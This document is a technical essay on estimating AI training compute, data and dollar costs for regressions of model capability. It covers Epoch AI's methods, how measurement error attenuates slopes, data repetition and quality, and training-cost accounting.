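Researchers who train models for an experiment know each model's parameter count and number of training tokens. A regression across published models usually relies on outside estimates of training compute, many of them from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of thousands of models. The database's guide, *Estimation*, describes two main methods. One calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. The other multiplies the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran.

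### Counting the operations

The analyst adds up the operations each layer performs on one token in the forward pass, multiplies by three to include the backward pass, and multiplies by D, the number of tokens processed in training. For a standard language model with N parameters, this reduces to 6ND.

Epoch's worked example is the first transformer, a translation model from 2017. It has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers. Each pair contains three attention blocks, at about 2.6 million operations per token, and two fully connected blocks, at about 17 million. The six pairs together take about 250 million operations per token. A final layer, which scores 30,000 possible next tokens, brings the total to 310 million. The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, so

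C ≈ 3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Using all 213 million of the model's parameters in 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is more than a third too high. About 62 million of those parameters are in embedding tables, and excluding them gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Epoch grades its estimates by how much the analyst had to assume. The developers of this model reported everything needed for the calculation, so the estimate gets the top grade, "Confident". For that grade, Epoch gives a 90 per cent interval of a factor of three either way, which here is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ to 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

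### Chips, time, peak speed and utilisation

Developers who don't describe a model's architecture sometimes mention the hardware. The formula is then

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the manufacturer's peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent utilisation.

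OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single NVIDIA V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30 per cent utilisation,

C ≈ 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At 50 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². Epoch's top grade allows for this sort of uncertainty and would put the range at 2.7 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²². But OpenAI did not state the number format either, and Epoch assumed 16 bits because a large company in 2020 would probably have used the faster format. The number format is also unstated for MedBERT, a smaller model. Epoch reckons that the format could change that estimate fourfold, so it grades the estimate "Likely", with an interval of a factor of ten either way.

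Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from GPU time where it can, because utilisation is hard to guess. Its earlier guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, applied both methods to a few models and found that the estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Those models were unusually well documented, so this is only weak evidence that the methods agree for other models.

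The European Commission (2025) gives the same two formulas in its guidelines to the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers whose models exceed certain compute thresholds. It asks developers, who can see their own logs, for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. One of its examples shows why it helps to check one formula against the other. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 hours on H100 chips by their peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under 6ND, a model of that size would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest token count among the Commission's other examples. Either the utilisation was much lower than 50 per cent or the hours included work other than ordinary training.

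### How random error flattens the slope

Let x be the true logarithm (base 10) of a model's compute, and let its capability be y = α + βx + ε. The researcher sees only w = x + u, where u is the error in the estimate. The fitted slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. If u is unrelated to both x and ε, it adds nothing to the covariance, which remains β times the variance of x. It does add to the variance of w. In a large sample, the fitted slope therefore approaches

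$$\beta \times \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where σ_x is the true spread (standard deviation) of log compute and σ_u is the spread of the errors. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. It happens because the models with the highest recorded compute include many whose compute someone overestimated, and these score lower than their recorded compute would suggest.

With a true spread of 1 order of magnitude and an error of 0.5, the slope falls to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent of its true value. In a subsample with a spread of 0.5 and the same error, it falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 50 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for Epoch's three grades, with the half-width of each 90 per cent interval divided by 1.645 to give a standard deviation.

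| Epoch's grade | 90% interval | Error, in orders of magnitude | Slope kept at a spread of 1 | Slope kept at a spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold either way | 0.30 | 92% | 73% |
| Likely | 10-fold either way | 0.61 | 73% | 40% |
| Speculative | 31-fold either way | 0.91 | 55% | 23% |

These losses may be somewhat too large, because Epoch gives each model a single grade based on the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. The compute figure can therefore be more certain than the grade indicates.

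A spread of 1 is realistic for a broad sample. The 809 models of Mertens and colleagues have a recorded spread of about 0.95, if their log compute is roughly normal. The spread is far smaller among the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is Speculative because it rests on second-hand reports. If the true spread in such a group were 0.25 and every estimate were Speculative, the regression would recover 7 per cent of the true slope.

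Controls have much the same effect as a narrow sample. Fixed effects for developer and period remove the differences in compute between developers and between periods, so the slope depends on the differences that remain. They leave most of the error in place, because wrong guesses about utilisation are mostly specific to individual models. If the controls account for three quarters of the variance in true log compute, they reduce a spread of 1 to 0.5. With an error of 0.5, the slope then falls from 80 to 50 per cent of its true value. The fixed effects partly offset this by removing any error that all of a developer's models share.

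When error in compute estimates shrinks the measured effect of compute, part of that effect can appear as an effect of time. Epoch AI found that, from 2018 on, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year across 63 models that were among the ten largest at their release. Suppose that compute in a sample grows at this rate and that training recipes don't improve, so capability depends on compute alone. If error halves the compute slope after controlling for release date, the date coefficient picks up the other half of the gain. Researchers often divide the date coefficient by the compute coefficient to express algorithmic progress as a yearly saving in compute. Here they would find a 4.2-fold saving each year when there was none. If the slope kept 80 per cent of its value, the spurious saving would be 1.4-fold a year.

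A researcher who knows the size of the error can correct the slope by dividing it by the attenuation factor. The researcher could find that size by using both methods to estimate each model's compute, because if the two methods' errors are independent, the covariance between the estimates equals the true variance. Few models have enough documentation for both methods.

The correction can also overshoot, because some errors in recorded compute don't flatten the slope. When a paper doesn't name its chip, Epoch recommends filling in the average speed of the chips that other papers used that year. The true speeds then scatter around the recorded value, which is the reverse of ordinary measurement error. This adds noise but doesn't flatten the slope, provided the average is right and the deviations from it are unrelated to the rest of the recorded compute.

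### Errors that are not random

If a paper doesn't state the number format and the chip has a fast 16-bit mode, Epoch assumes the developer used that mode. This overstates the compute of any team that left it off. Epoch asked a few doctoral students, and most said they made little effort to optimise their training runs. Academic teams also tend to train smaller models. Overstating the compute of small models compresses the recorded range of compute and makes the slope steeper, the opposite of what random error does.

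Utilisation is a problem because it may have changed over time. Published figures run from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's later LaMDA. Only 22 of the 63 models in Epoch's growth study had a utilisation estimate. Those estimates rose by about 10 per cent a year, with an interval that just reaches zero. If the trend is real, assuming 30 per cent throughout will understate the growth of compute by the same amount.

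A more serious error comes from a third method, which Epoch uses when it knows almost nothing about a model's design or hardware. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the other model's scores. This is a reasonable way to judge how big the model is, but it is circular in a regression of scores on compute, because the point lies on the earlier curve by construction. A model that scores well because of an excellent training recipe is recorded as having used a lot of compute. Epoch tells users to leave these estimates out of such regressions, and the database has a field for the method behind each figure so users can identify them.

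### Compute outside the final run

Even an exact count of the final training run may miss computation that improved the model. In an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI says its figure is the unweighted sum of the compute used in pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and *post-training*, the later stages that refine it. The Commission's measure for the most powerful models is broader, but it also allows developers to leave much out.

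| Compute spent on | Epoch's figure | Commission's cumulative figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Left out | Counted, including discarded data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | May be left out |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Left out | May be left out |
| Training reward models | Left out | May be left out |
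| Experiments that taught the developer something | Left out | May be left out |
| Answering questions after release | Left out | Left out |

DataHub's copy of the database lists post-training compute in a separate field, so users also need to check whether their compute figure includes it.

In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate the internal outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. A line plotting capability against compute through these two points would be almost flat. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would give DistilBERT a higher total than BERT, but would overstate the compute needed to train another student from the same teacher. A teacher can also have many students, and there is no agreed way to divide its compute among them. The problem affects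 current models too, because Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

*Synthetic data* is training text that another model wrote. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Leaving this out lowers log compute by about 0.1, which is well within the error of even a Confident estimate. The compute used to train GPT-4o, which wrote the text, is a larger omission.

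Reinforcement learning after pre-training rewards a model for good answers, and developers now use it to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch counts this compute but weights each operation the same as one in pre-training. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent, using about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and GPT-4o scored 48. Epoch's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more training compute. If so, the slope between the two is at least 31 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 0.79 across published models, though on a different test.

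Part of o1's gain came from inference compute. The same trained model can score quite differently depending on how long it is allowed to reason and whether it can search the web or run code, even though its training compute is fixed. A regression can account for this by comparing models under the same settings or by adding compute per answer as a second input, but most developers don't publish compute per answer.

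### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Epoch thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding.

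OpenAI published no figure for either model, so the comparison rests on indirect evidence. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing the team as "aiming for another 10x jump" in compute with that model. For GPT-5, Epoch reasons from how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. Until late 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much for pre-training. New methods for training models to reason then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. A developer who had used 100 units for pre-training and 1 for post-training could now use 10 and 1, reducing the recorded total about ninefold. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough and says it varies by benchmark.

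OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, it did not have time to run the experiments and produce the training data this would have required, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers expected a release. Epoch expected post-training to become a large enough part of total training compute that GPT-6 would again need more compute.

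If capability is regressed on training compute, the line through GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 slopes downwards. Controlling for release date would attribute GPT-5's advantage to algorithmic progress, which is correct to the extent that the training recipe improved. But Epoch also raises the possibility that developers use a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, in which case some of the apparent saving is unrecorded compute. OpenAI's total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because its research spending had grown so much in between, so even the direction of the change depends on which compute is counted.

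### Models without an estimate

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked developers to publish their compute so that outsiders could tell the effect of scale from that of better algorithms. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. These three companies made 38 of the 95 notable models that the report counts for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet over time. Those figures cover everything the company runs, so they cannot be assigned to one model.

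The published estimates for 2025 are therefore uneven. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 3, from February, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known training run when Epoch AI summarised its data in July 2026. Stanford HAI also plots estimates for the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.6. Anyone can apply 6ND to openly released models whose developers state the number of tokens. A comment in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* does this for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 and gets about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each. The same comment's figure for GPT-4.5, 100 to 200 times as much, is an informed guess.

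The evidence is thinner for 2026. A participant in another forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is plausibly large enough to make good use of 10²⁷ FLOP. This is a guess about what the model's size would allow, not an estimate of the compute used to train it. If Mythos did use that much, its training run was larger than the largest known run in Epoch's summary.

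The effect of these gaps on a slope depends on why the models are missing. If the top fifth of models by compute are missing, the estimated slope is still right on average, provided the relation is linear and compute is measured exactly. But the remaining models vary less in compute. If log compute is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the full sample, the standard deviation among the remaining models is about 0.76. A measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5 then reduces the estimated slope to 70 per cent of its true value, compared with 80 per cent in the full sample.

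Losing the top fifth of models by capability biases the slope more. This mostly removes high-compute models that performed well, while most low-compute models remain. If log compute and capability are both normally distributed and compute explains half the variance in capability, the slope falls to about 74 per cent of its true value even when every compute figure is exact. The real gaps in the data are probably closer to this case. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored above GPT-5 on the capability index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and both come from companies that withhold training details.

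Missing data also distorts estimates of growth in compute. In Epoch's study of 63 models, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold, with each rate based on the models for which that value is known. Multiplying these rates gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, but the product of the three values grew 4.3-fold a year among the models for which all three are known. Epoch attributes the difference to the different gaps in each series, and its confidence intervals include both figures.

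Including models from secretive developers means accepting Speculative compute estimates, which flatten the slope, but excluding those models can flatten it too. The two choices bias the estimated effect of time in opposite directions. Noisy compute estimates tend to inflate it by attributing to time some gains that came from compute. Excluding the best recent models makes progress over time look slower than it was, because only weaker models remain in the data for the latest years.

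## Measuring training data

Anyone who knows two of a model's compute, parameters and tokens can calculate the third from C = 6ND. In logarithms, the rule becomes

$$\ln C = \ln 6 + \ln N + \ln D$$

When compute is calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a regression can include the logarithms of any two of compute, parameters and tokens, but not all three. The three are *perfectly collinear*, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. If the compute figures come from hardware records instead, the identity holds only roughly and the software will produce three coefficients, but these depend on small gaps between the recorded compute and 6ND, which are largely measurement error.

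### What stays fixed when the data grows

Suppose that capability is y = a + b_N ln N + b_D ln D. Using the identity to replace parameters with compute gives

$$y = a' + b_N \ln C + (b_D - b_N) \ln D$$

Controlling for compute instead of model size leaves the predictions the same but changes the coefficient on data from b_D to b_D − b_N. This is because training on more tokens requires a smaller model when compute is fixed, but more compute when model size is fixed. Controlling for tokens per parameter gives b_D + b_N, because the model then grows along with the data.

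The table shows how much this matters. It gives the change in loss from doubling the number of tokens, starting from Chinchilla or Gopher, calculated using the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Held fixed | What else changes | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Compute doubles | −0.017 | −0.030 |
| Compute | Model size halves | +0.005 | −0.016 |
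| Tokens per parameter | Model size doubles, compute quadruples | −0.034 | −0.040 |

Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, close to the best split, so shifting much more of its compute from parameters to data would have made it slightly worse. Gopher had about one token per parameter, and its developers could have got a better model from the same compute by training a smaller one on more text. In a regression that controls for compute, data can therefore appear to help, hurt or do nothing, depending on how close the models in the sample are to the best split.

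If every developer used the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D would also be collinear and no regression could separate their effects. Videau and colleagues describe a fixed ratio as typical of frontier models. Variation in the ratio helps, but it has to be large. If log N has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, the log of the ratio has one of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated, the standard error on b_D is five times that on b_N + b_D. With such a sample, one can estimate the gain from a larger training run fairly precisely, but not how much of that gain came from the data.

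### Repeated tokens

D is the total number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats. One pass through a dataset is an *epoch*. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much repeated data helps by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens and varied the number of unique tokens. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

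They then replaced D in the loss formula with an effective number of tokens. With U unique tokens and r repetitions (one fewer than the number of epochs),

$$D' = U + U r^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/r^{*}}\right)$$

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates r*, the constant that sets how quickly repeated data loses value, at about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. Counting all the tokens as fresh overstates D by 0.03 orders of magnitude at four epochs and 0.18 at 16, which is a modest error for a regression across published models. But the error distorts the slope if developers of larger models repeat their data more.

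The formula assumes that repetition can never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was false, because some of their models got worse partway through training, including those trained for 44 epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size trained for a single epoch. Where they had a single-epoch run on the same text, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than that run. No effective number of tokens between U and D can describe such a result. They got a much better fit by keeping D and adding a penalty for repetition. Compared with the same quantity of fresh text, the extra loss in bits per byte was about

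$$0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

where R is the number of epochs and N includes embeddings. A model that sees five unique tokens per parameter four times has a z of 0.6 and loses about 0.01 bits per byte, which agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that four epochs do little harm. A model four times as large, trained on the same text for the same four epochs, loses about 0.05. The value of a repeated token therefore depends on the size of the model, and one cannot calculate effective data from the dataset alone.

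Earlier studies reached seemingly conflicting results on whether repeating data harms larger models more. Chai and Xiong attribute this to differences in what the studies held fixed. When every model had the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to under 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs stayed near 4 on web text. When they fixed total tokens per parameter and repeated part of the data, heavy repetition harmed the larger models less.

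With the same N, U and R, showing each block of text several times in a row instead of once per epoch raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong's models were small and trained without weight decay, a standard technique that makes repetition less harmful. The constants may therefore not apply to commercial models. Recording unique tokens and epochs separately would at least let later researchers apply a better correction.

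### Tokenisers

The number of tokens in a text depends on the *tokeniser*, the program that splits the text into tokens. Four terabytes of text make 1 trillion tokens at an average of 4 bytes each, but 800 billion at 5 bytes. By the 6ND rule, a model of a given size would use a fifth less compute to train on the same text with the 5-byte tokeniser. Its loss per token would not be comparable with that of a model using the 4-byte tokeniser, because each token covers more text. Loss per byte avoids this problem, and bytes are a better measure of dataset size than tokens when tokenisers differ.

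If each developer kept one tokeniser, developer fixed effects would absorb much of the difference. But a tokeniser that improves from one generation to the next will look like progress over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate from the literature that better tokenisers made training 1.68 times as efficient, but excludes it from its totals as too uncertain.

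### Filtering, code and synthetic text

Even with one tokeniser and no repetition, equal numbers of tokens can have very different effects. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, so that N, D and C were the same for every model, and varied only the source of the tokens. Replacing up to half the natural-language text with Python code did not lower the average score on 19 language tasks. Keeping only the quarter of the documents that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and training on them nearly twice, improved results.

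The mix of data can also change the exponents. König and colleagues cite *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), a report on an early DeepSeek model, among other studies for the claim that a scaling law holds only for one mix of text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues write in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026) that the DeepSeek team speculated that different training data contributed to the disagreement between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues.

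Ardalani and colleagues tested the effect of data directly. They made 23 datasets from the same web crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text, and trained over 2,000 models on them. For the first filtered dataset, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.477. After they also removed offensive material, a step most papers would describe in one sentence, the exponent fell to 0.299. This drop of 0.18 is almost as large as the historical gap between 0.73 and 0.50.

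Synthetic text also changes the exponents. The fitted constants imply an exponent for model size of about 0.46 on ordinary web text and 0.38 on web text that a language model had rewritten as questions and answers. Mixtures of the two did better than either alone, but the best share of synthetic text changed with scale. A token of synthetic text is therefore not equivalent to a fixed number of web tokens, even before counting the compute used to generate it.

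The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Ardalani and colleagues project that the best number of tokens per parameter could differ 182-fold between datasets at the compute of Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. That compute is about 4,000 times what it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, the largest model size and token count in their study. They also find that datasets with a larger coefficient nearly always have a larger exponent. They interpret this as a real tension between the two, but fitting errors would produce the same pattern, because over a limited range a rise in one can offset a rise in the other.

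### Adding data quality to the formula

The simplest way to include quality is to multiply the number of tokens by a factor q:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(qD)^{\beta}}$$

If q is 2, each token counts as two ordinary ones. Ardalani and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal of this kind by Chang and colleagues, and another by Goyal and colleagues that ties quality to the exponent β. The factor q is convenient because it expresses quality in tokens. But a constant q only changes the coefficient on data, from B to B/q^β, so it cannot represent a dataset that changes β.

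No single value of q can represent the quality of a dataset if q depends on both the scale and the test, as the effect of removing exact duplicates suggests it does. With Ardalani and colleagues' constants for the data term, 100 billion tokens of text without duplicates are worth about 46 times as many tokens of the original, but at 10 trillion tokens the factor falls to about 31. Both factors seem implausibly high for a step that removed only 17 per cent of the text, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that removing duplicates did not help their models. They judged models by tasks, whereas Ardalani and colleagues used loss, which may explain part of the difference.

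A regression also needs a quality measure that is independent of the outcome. The surest check is whether someone could compute the measure before training any model on the data, without using the benchmark that the regression will explain. Measures in current use differ a good deal on this:

| Quality measure | Where it comes from | Independent of the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio, word-level entropy, share of duplicates | The text alone | Yes |
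| Predictability to a reference model | The text and the reference model's training data | Mostly, if the reference text is unrelated to the test |
| Score from a classifier trained on what improves models | Earlier training results | Only if the earlier tests were unrelated to the new one |
| Fitted q | The losses in the regression | No |

A fitted q improves the fit by construction. It can still be useful if a researcher estimates it on some training runs and then uses it to predict the scores of others, preferably on different tests. Without that step, saying that a model is good because its tokens had a high q only restates its score.

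A measure that is independent of the training results may still fail to capture quality. Chai and Xiong trained models separately on seven sources and found that heavy repetition did more harm when the source had lower entropy, meaning more predictable tokens (correlation −0.89). Entropy is independent of the training results, but here it predicts how well text withstands repetition. Code had the lowest entropy of the seven, yet adding code sharply improved scores on two of the language tasks in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments.

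A dataset's rank can also change with the test. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked their 14 filtered datasets by any one constant of the loss formula, the average correlation between rankings on different validation texts was 0.32 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 to 0.91 for the synthetic datasets. A researcher who needs a single quality variable would do best to choose it for a stated use and check it on several tests.

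### Data quality recorded as algorithmic progress

Most regressions across published models have no variable for data quality. Researchers read the date coefficient as algorithmic progress, but if developers' filtering improves each year, the coefficient includes the effect of that improvement as well as any from better architectures and optimisers. Adding token count as a variable would not help, because better filtering often reduces the number of tokens.

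Some researchers deliberately count improvements in data as algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* defines a training recipe as algorithms and data together, so its estimates of "algorithmic quality" cover both. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also lists data quality among the gains "often called algorithmic progress". Including data is fine when estimating how much less compute a given capability needs each year, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a larger number of researchers could achieve with the same data.

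The share of algorithmic progress that comes from data is disputed. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that the share is large and that data should have its own term in models of AI progress, but it relies on its author's experience and offers no detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that data quality accounts for most software progress.

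Gundlach and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Extrapolating from small experiments, they attributed a factor of 3,360 to changes in architecture and training methods. That leaves a factor of about 6.5 for data selection, tokenisers, smaller innovations and errors in the extrapolation. They did not vary the training data, partly because loss is hard to compare between datasets, but they cite *DataComp-LM*, a 2024 comparison of training sets. It found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although it claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset.

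The remainder of 6.5 is a poor estimate of the contribution of data, since any error in the other factors changes it. The largest of those factors, 352, is for replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. It depends on extrapolating a difference in exponents far beyond the scale of the experiments.

### Crossing old and new data with old and new methods

Published models almost always combine methods and data from the same period, so the two are nearly collinear, as N and D are when every developer uses the same ratio. An experimenter can separate their effects by training models on all four combinations of old and new methods with old and new data. Comparing the gain from new data under the old method with the gain under the new method also shows whether the improvements depend on each other.

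Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger version with seven public training methods and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The methods range from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from a much larger crawl. All the models used the same tokeniser. Because losses on different datasets are not comparable, Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

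They measured each gain by how much less compute a newer method or dataset needed to match an older one's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. They also regressed the scores of all 49 combinations of method and dataset, at about a third of that compute, on separate effects for each. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because these separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variance.

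Patel and Han's compute figures suggest more overlap than that. If the 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from methods were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Crediting data with its full factor of 12 leaves a factor of 1.25 for methods, while crediting methods with their full 3.7 leaves about 4 for data. Data is the larger factor either way, but its share, measured in logarithms, ranges from about 52 to 92 per cent depending on which gain one counts first.

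The choice of test affects the result too. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with OLMES questions. UltraFineWeb was built using a classifier trained to predict which text improves models, so some of its advantage may arise because the tests used to build it resemble OLMES. The datasets might well rank differently on coding problems.

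These results are consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest gain came from the move to transformers. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison does not include that gain. Gundlach and colleagues also measured loss, which may improve less with better data than question-answering scores do.

Scale is the main reason not to apply the figures of 12 and 3.7 to frontier models. Patel and Han's largest budget is a fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. They expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both poor and good text and would have to repeat a heavily filtered dataset many times. Many newer methods, by contrast, are designed to keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that barely shows up in a small experiment. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data and text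 from new sources, both of which could have increased data's contribution.

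## Measuring inputs in dollars

Spending is the easiest way to combine several inputs into one variable, because tokens, operations and researchers' working hours have different units but all have a cost in dollars. It is also the right variable for questions about money, such as what score a laboratory can expect from a given budget, how long investment can keep growing, or who can afford to train a competitive model.

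Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose budget grows every year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Let g_h be the yearly growth factor of operations per dollar, g_a that of algorithms and data, and g_i that of investment. The two developers start with the same *effective compute*, C₀, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently they use it. After t years they have

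$$C_{\text{fixed}} = C_0\,(g_h g_a)^t \qquad C_{\text{growing}} = C_0\,(g_i g_h g_a)^t$$

If operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold a year, a fixed budget buys 5.4 times as many operations after five years. A budget that grows 2.5-fold a year buys 525 times as many. Better algorithms multiply both figures by the same factor. A regression on compute alone cannot predict what the fixed budget will achieve in five years, because that depends on the price of compute.

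Dollars are a misleading measure of input when the question is how a model responds to training. Two developers who run the same code on the same chips get the same model, even if one pays twice as much to rent them. If a chip shortage doubled prices, the recorded input for the same training run would double, but the model would be no better.

### Costing a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their preferred method charges each run for electricity and for the value the chips lose while it lasts. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, so the team set the rate of depreciation equal to the growth of operations per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude (about 1.4-fold) a year. The hardware part of the cost is then

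$$\text{cost} \approx V \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times 0.14 \ln 10$$

where V is the value of one chip when training starts, including its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose that a chip costs $30,000 and training starts a year after it becomes available. By then it is worth 72 per cent of its price, or about $21,700, and using it for an hour costs about $0.80. A million chip-hours would cost $800,000 before electricity.

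Another method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider. This needs less information but gives costs about twice as high on average, because most large developers own their chips or have private rental agreements. A third method covers the whole project, including experiments, failed runs and staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models, GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that a project uses 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, and they estimated staff costs from each paper's list of contributors. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total, or 19 to 33 per cent excluding their company shares, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent.

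| What the cost covers | Models | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip depreciation and energy | 41 | 2.4-fold (2.0 to 2.9) |
| The same, without Google's own chips | 22 | 3.0-fold (2.4 to 3.7) |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5-fold (2.1 to 3.1) |
| Buying the hardware outright | 40 | 2.5-fold (2.1 to 3.0) |
| Whole project with staff | 4 | No estimate |

The methods' estimates differ much more in the level of costs than in their growth. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but its depreciation and energy during the final run came to about $40 million. This twentyfold difference would have little effect on a regression in logarithms if it were the same for every model. Google's chips affect the growth rate more. The team had to estimate their production cost, but could look up prices for most other chips.

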